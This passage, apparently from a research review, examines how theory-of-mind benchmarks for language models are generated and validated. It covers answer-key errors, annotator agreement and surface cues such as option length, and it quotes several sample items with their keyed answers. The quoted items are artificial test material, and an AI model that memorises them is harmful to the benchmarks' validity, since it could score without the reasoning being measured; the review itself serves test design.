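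Such faults seem to be uncommon. Gandhi and colleagues report that GPT-4 got a person's awareness of the event wrong in 1–2% of cases and broke the format in another 2–3%, which the program could detect and reject. Human raters judged a sample of the items at least as good as expert-written ones. The older models GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 made many more common-sense errors, even when Gandhi and colleagues split the work into stages and had the model check and revise its own output.

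For action prediction, the main advantage of Gandhi and colleagues' stories over CogToM's is that each has a counterpart in which one changed sentence reverses the answer. They give a model credit for a false-belief item only if it also passes the true-belief version. Zhiwei's scene in the park had no such counterpart.

### A small language for stories

Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM, a generator that uses a program rather than a language model to determine the answer key. They wrote a small programming language in which each action in a story updates a record of the world and of every character's beliefs.

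The record, or state, has three parts. The world state *ws* contains the physical facts, such as where the apple is. The first-order beliefs *b₁* are what each person thinks is true. The second-order beliefs *b₂* are what each person thinks every other person believes. An action is a function that takes one state and returns the next, and a story is a sequence of actions.

When Beth leaves the kitchen, for instance, the function changes her location in *ws* from "kitchen" to "not kitchen". It then finds the witnesses, who are all the people in the kitchen at that moment, including Beth:

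W = {p : ws(p, room) = kitchen}

Everyone in W now believes that Beth has left the kitchen, while everyone else assumes that she is still there. For second-order beliefs, person *p* thinks that person *q* knows she has left only if both of them are in W. As a precondition, Beth must be in the kitchen before the program can use the action.

People can also enter rooms, move an object to another container or room, change its condition, pass on news, or chat about a topic, privately or in front of everyone present. Two modifiers create differences in what the witnesses know. One adds a secret observer, such as someone watching through a security camera. The other makes someone present miss the event without the others realising, for example because they are looking at their phone.

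A four-action story shows how the record works. Anne, Beth and Charles are in the kitchen, and all three have seen that the apple is in the box.

1. Beth leaves the kitchen.
2. Anne moves the apple to the drawer. Beth watches this in secret through the window.
3. Anne leaves the kitchen.
4. Charles moves the apple to the bag.

| After action | Apple is in | Anne believes | Beth believes | Charles believes | Anne thinks Beth believes |
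|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | box | box | box | box | box |
| 1 | box | box | box | box | box |
| 2 | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | box |
| 3 | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | box |
| 4 | bag | drawer | drawer | bag | box |

In the second action, Beth's belief changes but Anne's idea of what Beth believes doesn't, because Anne doesn't know that Beth is watching. In the fourth, only Charles's belief changes, because he is alone in the room and Beth secretly watched only the second action.

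The program can now fill in its question templates and read the answers off the last row. The answer to "Where is the apple?" is the bag, the answer to "Where will Anne search for it?" is the drawer, and the answer to "Where does Anne think Beth will search?" is the box. The program also keeps the previous states, so it can ask where the apple was before an earlier action. It writes the questions and answers without a language model. The table also makes it easy to find what Sclar and colleagues call "interesting" questions, whose answer depends on whom the question is about. "Where will Anne search?" is interesting because the answer for Charles is different.

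ExploreToM does use a language model to supply the names, rooms, objects and containers, all in a single request so that they suit each other. ToMi's generator picks objects and containers independently, which can lead to odd combinations. A language model also suggests ways an object might change. One hand-written function handles both peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate, because both changes are visible and so affect people's beliefs in the same way. Poisoning the apple needs the rule for invisible changes, because someone who was away when it happened would have no reason to suspect it.

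A language model can also turn the list of actions into natural prose, one action at a time, but this makes the program's answers somewhat less reliable. Human answers matched the program's on 99% of 100 questions about the bare lists and 89% of another 100 questions about prose stories. The rewriting sometimes introduced ambiguity and sometimes made a character's state of mind more explicit, as Gemini did in CoMMET. Sclar and colleagues therefore use the bare lists for testing and the prose only for training. They also search for stories that a chosen model gets wrong, so their test stories are not a random sample of what the language can produce.

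The answers are certain only under the program's rules, some of which are more rigid than real people's reasoning. In the story above, Beth believes that Anne is in the kitchen after Anne has left, and she would still believe it a week later if nobody told her otherwise. Real people expect things to change while they are away. This hardly matters in a short story about an apple, and the 99% agreement suggests that readers readily accept the rules. It would matter more in a story that covers a long time, or one in which Beth knows that Charles likes to tidy up.

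### Storyboards for goals and preferences

Characters in ExploreToM move things for no reason. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that the stories don't necessarily follow from anyone's goals, so its language is of little use for items about intentions. Getachew and Saparov (2025) go a little further in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*. With their StorySim, a person specifies the important events and a program fills in the rest at random.

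The specification is a "storyboard", written D = (C, φ, G, E, n). C is the set of characters, φ is the action they can take (usually entering a place), and G is a map showing which places they can reach directly from each place. E is the list of programmed events, each with its time, and n is the total number of events. Templates turn each event into a sentence. Changing φ and G changes the setting but keeps the logic, and Getachew and Saparov also produced stories about people joining conference calls and jumping in and out of holes in a field.

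Their main belief task has eight characters, six places and 100 events. At step 10, the storyboard brings two characters, say Bob and Alice, to the same place. At step 11, Alice goes somewhere else, and Bob knows where, because the instructions say that people can see where anyone leaving their location goes. After a chosen delay, Alice moves again without Bob's knowledge (at step 42 if the delay is 30). Random events fill the delay and the rest of the story, but none involves Bob or Alice, so he can't run into her and correct his mistake. The answer to "Where does Bob think Alice is?" must therefore be the place she went to at step 11. Twelve students who each answered 50 of these questions were right 96% of the time on average.

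This precision would be hard to get from a language model. When Getachew and Saparov asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to write stories that met the same specifications, it often failed. Their own program also made an error in one printed story, where Alice enters room 2 twice without leaving it in between. ExploreToM's precondition for entering a room would have prevented this.

In one story from StorySim's goal task, Frank goes from room 2 to the hallway and then to room 4. Bob appears in the same three places in the same order, each time a little after Frank, while several other people move around. The question is whom Bob is "clearly trying to follow", and the expected answer is Frank. The program can guarantee how Bob moves but not that he intends to follow Frank, since both might be going to the same meeting. A model could also find Frank by comparing lists of rooms, without considering what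 Bob wants, and the wording of the question reveals that Bob is following someone.

The preference task relies even more on the person who wrote the storyboard. Visitors to a gallery look at paintings, and James asks Kevin how anyone could like the one in front of them. The test question is who, from Kevin's perspective, probably doesn't enjoy paintings. James is evidently the intended answer, although disliking one painting is weak evidence about paintings in general. The only informative line is James's rhetorical question, and a person had to decide what it implied before the program placed it among the other lines.

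### Working backwards from a planner

A more convincing way to set the answer key for an intention item is to start with a goal and simulate someone pursuing it. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator of household activities. The benchmark has 134 videos of a person looking for everyday objects in an apartment, with 300 questions about beliefs and 300 about goals. Each question comes with a video clip and a written description of the rooms and the person's actions.

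The program chooses an apartment, a goal such as finding a wine glass, and a starting position. The simulated person assigns a probability to each place where each object might be. The person can see everything in the same room except the contents of closed containers. A planner, a program that works out a sensible sequence of actions for reaching a goal, determines what the person does.

Jin and colleagues generate questions with a second program, which they call an "ideal observer". It starts with every possible combination of goal and belief and removes those whose beliefs conflict with what the person has seen. Next, it runs the planner on each remaining combination and removes those that would have led to different actions. It then pairs a combination it kept with one it removed, and the one it kept becomes the keyed answer. GPT-4 only improves the wording of the descriptions.

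In one example, Mary walks to a kitchen cabinet that contains a bag of chips, opens it and closes it again. The question is whether she has been trying to get the chips or a condiment bottle. The correct answer is the condiment bottle, because she would have taken the chips if she had wanted them. In another example, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that has no cupcake in it. The question is whether, if she has been trying to get a cupcake, she thinks there is one inside. She probably does, because otherwise she would be looking somewhere else.

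These are proper intention items, because the reader has to infer what a person wanted from what they did. The key is only the more probable option, as Jin and colleagues say, and it assumes that the person wants one thing and looks for it efficiently. Mary might have opened the cabinet to check whether there were any chips left. The range of intentions is also narrow. A planner for finding objects can't produce the two accomplices in CogToM's painting story, one of whom keeps quiet out of envy, and writing a planner that could would take a great deal of work.

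### Why hints are harder

To generate hinting items in the same way, a program would need something like a planner for remarks. Given what a speaker wants, it would have to say which remarks the speaker might make, and the listener's task would be to reason back from the remark to the wish. Formal models of pragmatics, the study of how people mean more than their words literally say, describe this reasoning. In the Bayesian version,

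P(m | u) = P(u | m) P(m) / Σ_m′ P(u | m′) P(m′)

where *u* is the remark, *m* is a possible meaning and the sum runs over all the meanings that the listener considers. P(m) is how likely the meaning is beforehand, and P(u | m) is how likely the speaker is to choose this remark in order to convey it.

The difficulty is that P(u | m) depends on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose Anna tells Dev at midnight that her train leaves at six, and she is equally likely to want him to go home and to be making small talk. She has four remarks she might use to get him to leave and twenty she might make as small talk. The remarks on each list are equally likely, and the one about the train is on both. The probability that she is hinting is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. If the researcher had thought of only five small-talk remarks, including the one about the train, the probability would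 be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20), or 56%, even though Anna's behavior is the same.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) note in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* that researchers often write these lists of alternatives by hand, which restricts the models to small sets of examples. They propose using a language model to generate and evaluate the alternatives, and explicit rules for the rest of the reasoning.

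Their most ambitious model uses the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. When a remark appears to break one of these expectations, the listener looks for a meaning that would explain why. The program uses a language model to identify which expectations the speaker appears to have broken and to generate possible interpretations, then uses these to choose among four answer options.

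This gave better results than asking the language model directly, but mainly with GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024), not GPT-4o (2024). The GPT-3.5-turbo version was also more likely than people to classify a speaker as having broken an expectation. The model may be a useful account of how people interpret remarks, but it isn't reliable enough to provide an answer key.

The items Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote to test it, which put different remarks into the same situation, are perhaps more useful to test builders. In one example, Betsy has been to a talent show where Alex performed, and a friend asks her how Alex did. If she replies that Alex sang a song, she has said too little, and the keyed answer is that the performance was dull. If she replies that Alex performed really well, the keyed answer is the literal meaning. This gives hinting items the kind of control that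 BigToM gives belief items, since a model that always infers a hidden meaning will fail the literal version.

People still have to decide what each remark means, and they may disagree. In another version, Betsy replies that Danny's performance was excellent. The keyed answer is that she doesn't want to talk about Alex's performance. Many readers would conclude that Alex performed badly, but that isn't one of the options. Tsvilodub and colleagues collected answers from 285 people, which at least shows how far ordinary readers share the keyed interpretation.

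A program can also control, to some extent, how indirect a remark is. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from research on requests in different cultures. "Open the window" is direct. "Can you open the window?" is indirect by convention (level 1), "I wish we had some fresh air" is a strong hint (level 2), and "The air feels stuffy" is a mild hint (level 3). The paper's guidelines define a strong hint as one that takes a single step of inference and a mild hint as one that takes two or more.

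A generator could use this scale by fixing the speaker's wish and then asking for a remark at each level. The correct answer would be the same at every level, and a direct version would show whether a model had understood the situation at all. Someone would still need to check that each remark conveys the wish, because "The air feels stuffy" can also be a complaint or a reason for leaving.

Kim and colleagues had people write their items rather than generating them this way, and had linguists and native speakers review them. Each of the 102 items (57 in Korean and 45 in English) combines a remark with a picture of the situation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025, together averaged 93%, 100% and 70% on the three levels in English, and 100%, 86% and 75% in Korean. The mild hints seem to be harder, though there are few items at each level.

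The pictures determine the meaning of the remarks less than intended. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the pictures so that they no longer matched the remarks, Gemini 3 still got 80% of the English items right, compared with 93% before, so it could evidently find many of the answers from the remark and the options alone.

Kim and colleagues also found errors caused by unfamiliarity with Korean food culture and social norms. Sclar and colleagues chose to work on beliefs partly because the answers are the same across cultures. A program that generates items about hints would need different rules for each community, and people in the same community might not agree on them.

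The table compares the methods. The last two rows are item sets written by people, which allow control over hints but have no computed answer key.

| Method | Who writes the story | Who sets the key | Abilities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, Le and colleagues | A program, from random events | The program's record of beliefs | Beliefs about where objects are |
| BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-4 writes single sentences and a program joins them | GPT-4 writes the possible answers and the condition determines which is right | Beliefs, and actions that follow from them |
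| ExploreToM, Sclar and colleagues | A program, with names and objects from a language model | The program's record of beliefs | First- and second-order beliefs, and who knows what |
| StorySim, Getachew and Saparov | A person specifies the main events and a program adds the rest | The specified events, as their author interprets them | Beliefs about where people are, simple goals, preferences |
| MMToM-QA, Jin and colleagues | A planner in a simulated household, with wording by GPT-4 | A program that rules out goals and beliefs | Goals and beliefs of someone looking for an object |
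| Talent-show items, Tsvilodub and colleagues | People | People, with survey answers for comparison | Implied meanings |
| Graded requests, Kim and colleagues | People | People, with expert review | Indirect requests |

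## Are the answer keys of generated items right?

An answer key is mistaken when the story settles the question and the key gives a different answer. It is disputed when the story supports two options and the key accepts only one. Test builders can fix a mistaken key by marking a different option as correct, but a disputed key usually requires a new question or story. A model's score doesn't reveal either fault, so test builders depend on people to answer or inspect the items.

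### What CogToM's annotators found

Tong and colleagues had two trained students answer every generated question independently. For each task they report five rates:

- Agreement is the share of questions on which both students chose the same option.
- Weak match is the share on which at least one student chose the answer that GPT-5.1 had proposed.
- Strong match is the share on which both students chose it.
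- Flagged questions are those in which at least one student saw a quality problem.
- Defective questions are those in which the final reviewer confirmed a fault, either in the question or in GPT-5.1's answer.

| Intention family | Agreement | Weak match | Strong match | Flagged | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed action | 95.79% | 100.00% | 95.79% | 4.21% | 5.26% |
| Accomplice | 98.82% | 92.35% | 91.18% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
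| Harmful intention | 92.94% | 100.00% | 92.94% | 0.00% | 1.18% |
| Action prediction | 76.58% | 96.40% | 74.77% | 1.80% | 14.41% |
| Hinting | 83.33% | 89.58% | 79.17% | 8.33% | 11.46% |
| Persuasion | 100.00% | 99.01% | 99.01% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
| Figure of speech | 100.00% | 97.12% | 97.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These rates describe the Chinese questions before the reviewer revised or discarded the bad ones, so the released families should contain fewer faults than the last column indicates. The rates also exclude any mistakes introduced later in the English translation.

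Action prediction did worst. Its percentages are consistent with a batch of 111 questions, in which the two trained students disagreed with each other on 26 and the reviewer found 16 defective. The reviewer therefore judged at least ten questions sound even though the students had disagreed on the answer. The students flagged only two questions, so they left at least 14 of the 16 defective ones unflagged. Ambiguity is easy to overlook because a reader who has settled on one interpretation has no reason to look for another.

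Neither student chose GPT-5.1's answer on ten of the 96 hinting questions, compared with four of the action prediction questions. This suggests that GPT-5.1 misinterpreted hints more often than it mispredicted actions. Both students agreed with most of its action predictions, and they split on nearly all the rest.

Averaging the weak and strong rates gives the proportion of all student answers that matched GPT-5.1's: 85.6% for action prediction, 84.4% for hinting and 96.5% for harmful intention.

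Some agreement is luck. Two people who guess among four equally likely options will agree a quarter of the time. The standard correction is

κ = (A − c) / (1 − c)

where A is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from chance. With c = 0.25, the corrected agreement is about 0.69 for action prediction, 0.78 for hinting and 0.91 for harmful intention. Four options are rarely equally tempting, though. If two of them are obviously wrong, guessers agree half the time, and the values for action prediction and hinting fall to 0.53 and 0.67.

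The harmful intention questions have a well-defined answer key. The students disagreed on 12 of about 170 questions and the reviewer found only two defects, so here too the reviewer judged the question sound in at least ten of these cases. But these disagreements were probably slips, because the right answer depends on whether the label on the fluid gave a warning and whether the fluid was dangerous, and a reviewer can point to the words that settle both. In action prediction, the reviewer often has to weigh one guess about a character against another.

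### What this check can miss

The procedure is good at catching mistaken keys. In another CogToM task, about persuading someone who wants something different, the two students agreed on every question but rejected GPT-5.1's answer on 17% of them. The reviewer also found 17% of the questions defective.

Disputed keys can go unreviewed. The reviewer examined a question only if a student had flagged it or had chosen a different answer from GPT-5.1. Both students gave GPT-5.1's answer on 83 of the 111 action prediction questions, so the reviewer examined those only if a student had flagged them. Suppose 70% of readers would choose the keyed option and 30% a particular rival. Two readers would both choose the key with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so about half of such questions would reach the reviewer only if flagged. With a 60 to 40 split, the figure would be 36%.

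The students' training makes shared errors more likely, because they may have learned to answer as the team would. That raises agreement, but we can infer little from it about readers who haven't had the training.

In a few cases, the reviewer seems to have preferred GPT-5.1's answer to a unanimous human one. On 13 accomplice questions, both students chose the same option and GPT-5.1 had proposed another. The reviewer found only seven defects in the whole family, so must have upheld GPT-5.1 at least six times. The figure-of-speech family has three such questions and no defects. The reviewer consulted the students and may have had good reasons, but an outside reader should check these keys first.

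Professional test developers reject a much larger share of their items. *Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) studied 52,759 English and mathematics items from a US school testing programme, which had permanently rejected 34% of them. The reasons included poor content, bias and weak statistics, and some had nothing to do with content, so 34% is not the rate of wrong keys. The programme rejected 14% of the items before pupils tried them and another 20% during or after trials, which suggests that expert review alone would have let through more than half of the items that eventually failed. CogToM's equivalent of a trial had two test-takers per question.

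### Is the key for Zhiwei's next action right?

The action prediction item printed in CogToM, the scene in the park, shows how a disputed key can arise. According to the key, Zhiwei will respond to Mingda's eavesdropping by suggesting to Xiaolan that they move somewhere else.

There is a reasonable case for this. Zhiwei could have kept talking, but he glanced at Xiaolan, which suggests that Mingda's listening bothers him. If he wants privacy, only moving provides it, because ignoring Mingda leaves him within earshot and telling Xiaolan about him changes nothing by itself. The official explanation follows a clear rule, which is to work out what the character wants and choose the action that achieves it.

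But the rule leaves out Xiaolan's reply, which was to shake her head and keep reading the guide. People who silently consult a friend usually pay attention to the answer, and this one fits option A, continuing the conversation, at least as well as it fits moving. Even option D, telling her about Mingda, is possible, because she saw Zhiwei's glance but nothing in the story shows that she saw Mingda.

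The keyed answer would be clearly right if the question were "What could Zhiwei do to stop Mingda from hearing the plan?", but that wording would give away Zhiwei's intention, which the reader is supposed to infer. A better fix would be to change the story so that Xiaolan closes the guide and nods towards an empty bench. Option A would then no longer fit, and the reader would still have to infer what Xiaolan and Zhiwei want.

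### How people checked BigToM and SimpleToM

Gandhi and colleagues had people rate BigToM's items as well as answer them. Two of the researchers independently read 100 of the 200 templates in all 25 conditions, or 2,500 items. One judged that 92% of the stories followed the intended structure, and the other judged that 96% did. They also rated whether each story tested the intended behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were 4.33 and 4.35.

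In a second study, 200 people recruited online, who did not know the project's aims in detail, each rated 30 items. Twenty came from BigToM, five from false-belief and similar tests written by researchers, and five from Social IQa, a set of about 38,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about everyday situations. Each item received 20 ratings for how easy it was to understand, whether the question and answers made sense, and whether the correct answer was unambiguous.

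BigToM scored 1.15 points higher than Social IQa on average, and 1.54 points higher on lack of ambiguity. In one ambiguous Social IQa item, Lee tries to remain calm when nobody answers the phone call, and the question is what Lee needs to do before this. The options are to send a text, try again or pick up the phone. The last is marked correct, but Lee might well have sent a text first.

BigToM's advantage over the researchers' own items was much smaller, at 0.26 points, and it varied by researcher. BigToM's average works out at about 4.44, so its items were about as good as Kosinski's, which averaged 4.42, and better than Ullman's deliberately awkward variations, which averaged 3.81.

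These ratings support BigToM's belief items more than its action items, because the online raters saw only questions about beliefs. They also saw which answer was marked correct in the key, and accepting an answer is easier than working it out independently.

Gandhi and colleagues put the rate of commonsense errors at about 3%. One of the action prediction items they print is probably an example. Rashid is climbing a mountain when dense fog rolls in and reduces visibility on the trail, but he "does not notice the dense fog". The keyed answer is that he will walk on confidently. That follows from the story, but a climber could hardly fail to notice fog all around him.

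Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) found another fault when they combined questions from nine benchmarks in *Jev-ToM*. They dropped 50 of the 1,250 BigToM questions because the stories leave out an event that the answer key depends on. The remaining 1,200 come from 50 groups of related stories, so the program may have repeated one faulty condition in every group, though this is only an inference. If so, it illustrates a general risk of assembling items with a program, because one mistake in the assembly rules affects every template.

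*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) had people filter the items instead of rating a sample. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 3,600 two-sentence stories about someone who doesn't know something important. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story came with two possible next actions, in this case paying for the chips or reporting the mould.

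Three crowd workers answered four questions about every story:

1. Is the key information out of the ordinary?
2. Is the person unlikely to notice it?
3. Is the first action likely only if the person is unaware of it?
4. Is the second action likely only if the person is aware of it?

The last two questions are especially useful for action prediction because they test whether the answer depends on what the person knows. For Zhiwei, one such question would have been whether he would suggest moving only if he wanted privacy and carry on only if he didn't.

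Gu and colleagues selected workers using a test of five stories of varying quality, for which five of the researchers had first agreed on acceptable answers. Only 19 of the 100 workers who tried the test passed. The researchers kept a story only if none of its three workers answered "no" to any question. That left 1,147 stories, or 32%, with similar proportions for all four models.

The other 68% were not necessarily bad. Every story had to pass twelve judgements, and if each had an independent 9% chance of being a "no", only 0.91¹² = 32% of stories would remain. The filter is wasteful, but that matters little when a model can cheaply write more stories. The bigger problem is that it reduces coverage by removing stories in which sensible people might expect different things, which are common in social life.

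The workers also weren't asked to validate the SimpleToM question about whether the person's action in each story was reasonable, so the filter didn't cover it. Gu and colleagues did collect human answers to all the questions for 50 of the stories, and people were fairly consistent across question types.

Human checking can be even thinner when the reference answers are long. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list what each character in a story believes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists for 895 stories, after the researchers had compared its lists with human ones for 21 other stories, three of them hinting stories. When the researchers replaced Claude's lists with ones by Mistral Large, the scores of seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), rose by 1.56 to 7.12 points. Two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the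 rest of the ranking stayed the same. A difference of a few points on such a test may therefore depend on which model wrote the answer key.

### Human agreement and model accuracy

For each CogToM task, Tong and colleagues compared how often the two students agreed with the average accuracy of 22 models dating from July 2023 to late 2025. The two percentages were close for most tasks, and they take this as a sign that models and people perform similarly on those tasks.

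That conclusion is too generous, because two people usually agree with each other less often than either is correct. In action prediction, the students agreed with each other on 76.58% of the questions, but 85.6% of their answers matched GPT-5.1's. A model on the diagonal would score about nine points below the average student. The comparison also mixes two versions of the items, since the students answered them before they were corrected and the models answered them afterwards.

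The plot is more useful for interpreting low scores. In some tasks the students agreed on more than 90% of the questions while the models averaged between 30% and 80%. Ambiguous keys are unlikely to explain those low scores, so the models probably had trouble with the task or its format. This reading fits harmful intention, which had high agreement and which Tong and colleagues single out as a task on which models did markedly worse. A low score on action prediction would be harder to interpret, because a model might have misunderstood the character or chosen a reasonable alternative.

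The models did worst on perception, averaging below 30%. Tong and colleagues report 100% human agreement on these tasks, but their annotation statistics show 93.63% for picture identification, and the spatial task didn't go through the same double annotation.

### One key, or the spread of human answers?

People disagree about social questions even when the questions come from established benchmarks. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people rate every answer option for 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their judgements matched the published keys only 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 68% for Social IQa, where chance would give 33%, and 73% for identifying irony. The nine also included BigToM and ToMBench's ambiguous stories, which together must average roughly 68% if the overall figure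 is a simple average.

In one item, the task was to judge whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The keyed answer is no, but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, with a wide spread.

Palta and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, had people rate how plausible each answer option was by itself. In one Social IQa question, Casey's priority package still hasn't arrived after two weeks, and raters judged how likely Casey was to want to "wait for the order". For some questions, the option people rated most plausible was not the one in the answer key.

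Experts disagree too. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood, five expert raters answered questions about silent videos. Their accuracy ranged from 68% to 95% depending on the type of question, although they already knew the tasks. On questions about how people relate to each other, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 to 0.79, similar to that of CogToM's students.

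Checking answers against documented outcomes helps only partly. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) uses scenes from narrative video games. On-screen information or a flowchart of the plot can confirm the answers to 56.4% of its 532 items. The remaining answers, mainly about intentions, future behaviour and emotions, depend on an interpretation of the script. Even a confirmed outcome isn't necessarily a good key for action prediction, because a character may do something that no sensible viewer would have expected.

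Ying and colleagues conclude that a benchmark for human-like judgement should record the distribution of people's answers, at least for questions with no agreed standard of correctness. They exempt tasks such as proving theorems, where AI should not imitate human errors.

The case for a single key is that many social questions have right answers. Most three-year-olds answer false-belief questions wrongly, but nobody would change the key for that reason. Adults make mistakes too. *CoMMET* reports that its human responses varied more than the models' answers, but that some of this variety came from missed clues and carelessness. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a reference, not an upper limit.

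The key to a multiple-choice item only has to be the best of the options, and an answer that seems doubtful by itself may be clearly better than the others. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) found that letting language models see all the options together, instead of judging each one separately, raised their scores on Social IQa by up to 24%. This is a fair objection to studies that rate options one at a time, but it doesn't justify the key to Zhiwei's item, where the other answer remains plausible when the options are side by side.

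Items with free answers have no fixed options, but someone still has to decide which answers are good enough. In *CoMMET*, Chen and colleagues examined 89 responses by Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, on which three AI graders disagreed. Human experts agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 82% of them, GPT-5.4 on 55% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 29%.

An invented example shows what recording the spread would change. Suppose that 100 people answer Zhiwei's question, and 55 choose moving away, 35 carrying on, 7 telling Xiaolan and 3 inviting Mingda. A model could give a probability for each option, and its distance from the human answers would be

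d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i* and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. A model that is certain of moving away gets full marks under the single key, but its distance from the human answers is 0.45. A model that gives the four options 60%, 30%, 5% and 5% has a distance of only 0.07. It is much better at predicting what people would say.

The spread of answers also needs interpretation, because a percentage doesn't separate careless readers from people who thought carefully and disagreed. Ying and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each rating, which helps to distinguish a firm but moderate judgement from uncertainty. Asking for a short reason would also help. If people who chose option A mention Xiaolan's shake of the head, the item is ambiguous, but if they missed that Mingda was listening, the key may be right.

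A single key seems right for harmful intention and for most belief items, where the facts in the story settle the answer. For action prediction and hinting, it would be better to publish the share of people who chose each option alongside the key, and to count an answer as wrong only when few people chose it. This takes more than two annotators. If the true share for an option is 70%, a sample of 20 people will typically estimate it to within about 20 percentage points, and a sample of 100 to within about 9. Samples of 100 have been collected before. *Threading the Needle* (2025) uses a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human labels. At 100 readers per question, CogToM's 206 released action prediction and hinting questions would need 20,600 answers, not many more than the roughly 16,000 that the students gave to check 44 tasks.

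## Can surface cues give the answer away?

An item with a sound answer key is still a poor test if a model can find the keyed answer without understanding the story. Sometimes a model can do this by using a surface cue, a feature of wording, length or format that predicts the right option. The correct option might usually be the longest, for example, or echo a word in the question. Exams written for people have the same problem, but generation makes it worse because it can repeat the same cue across a whole family of items.

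### One habit, many items

Length is a common cue. The author of a multiple-choice question often adds a reason or a qualification to the correct option to make it clearly right. The wrong options need less care and come out shorter. If twenty people write five items each, their habits differ and partly cancel out, but if one language model writes all hundred from one prompt, a single habit can run through all of them. Suppose the correct option is the longest in 60% of a set of four-option items. A model that always chooses the longest option will score 60%, whereas random guessing gives 25% on average.

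In English, the keyed option is the longest in both CogToM items, the one about Zhiwei and the one about the auntie. Zhiwei's keyed option, suggesting a move, has 15 words, and the others have 9, 6 and 4. The auntie's keyed option, the warning about bird flu, has about 100 characters and the next longest has about 85, although both have 16 words. It is also the only option that contains the word "hinted". Since the question asks what she "really" meant, a model could match "hinted" to "really meant" without using the detail about the chicken.

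The printed examples for the seven intention families contain nine questions, and the correct answer is the longest option, in characters, in five of them. Always choosing the longest option would therefore get five right, while guessing would get two or three. In the figure-of-speech item, the correct answer is by far the longest option and the only one that contains the word "metaphor", but in the failed-action item about the sword, it is the shortest. Nine hand-picked examples are weak evidence about a set of 8,513 questions, and the options' relative lengths may differ in the Chinese originals.

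The printed examples are still a good reason to check the whole set, because they may have served as models for the rest. The roller-coaster item from one of the emotion tasks appears both among Tong and colleagues' printed examples and in the prompt they gave GPT-5.1. If the hinting example was in a prompt too, GPT-5.1 could have copied its key, which is long and contains the word "hinted".

The harmful-intention family shows how item design can weaken such a cue. Both printed questions have the same longest option, in which Wang reads the fatal warning, adds the insulin and harms the patient. That option is correct for only one question, so a model that always picks the longest option gets the other wrong.

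A short program could choose the longest option in every released question and report the score for each family. It could do the same for the shortest option and for telltale words. In the hinting family, which has 99 questions, a rule unrelated to the answers would get more than a third right only about one time in forty. The program can check only cues that somebody has thought of, so the test should also include giving a model the options alone and measuring how often it picks the correct answer.

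### Hiding part of the item

In the options-only test, the model sees the four options without the scene or the question. If it scores well above 25%, the length, wording or plausibility of the options may point to the correct answer. For example, few people would expect the right answer to the sword item to be killing the cat with a kitchen knife. The model might also remember the item from its training data. A high score shows that the item can be answered without the story, but not that the model ignores the story when it has one. A low score shows that the options alone don't give the answer away, though the story may still contain cues that do.

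Adding the question back before the scene is useful because the question can be a cue too. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that the wording of a question often reveals how many layers of belief the answer needs. They asked three models to work out the number of layers for questions from two false-belief benchmarks. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) struggled, GPT-4o-mini (2024) did well and GPT-4o (2024) was nearly perfect. They conclude that such benchmarks leave out an important part of theory of mind, which is realising that a situation calls for it.

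Surface cues are an especially strong problem in items about hinting. In ordinary life, nobody announces that a remark has a hidden meaning, and people usually miss a hint because they don't notice there was one. If the item asks what somebody really meant, the model doesn't have to notice the hint itself. Test builders could ask the same question about plain remarks, so that "she meant what she said" is sometimes the right answer.

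The **no-context** check removes the story but keeps the remark, the question and the options. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) used it in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, on expert-written English items about deceit, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and remarks that break a rule of conversation. In one item, Nate is on his way out when his wife points to an overflowing garbage bag and asks if he is leaving. Without the story, a reader has only her question to interpret and might well think she wants him to spend more time with the family, which is one of the wrong options.

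Hu and colleagues gave the shortened items to 30 people and to the three models that had done best on the full items, Tk-Instruct (11B), Flan-T5 (XL) and text-davinci-002, all from 2022. Accuracy fell most for irony, followed by deceit and rule-breaking remarks, and fell less for indirect requests and metaphors. People and models showed broadly the same pattern.

The human comparison changes what a high score means. People understand "I am getting cold" as a request to close a window even without a story, because the phrasing is so familiar. A model that does the same may know the convention just as people do. Such an item can still test knowledge of indirect language, but not whether a model uses the situation to interpret a remark, which is most of what we want to know with Corcoran's kind of hint. The graded requests with pictures had a similar weakness, since Gemini 3 (late 2025) could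 answer most of the English ones correctly with the wrong pictures.

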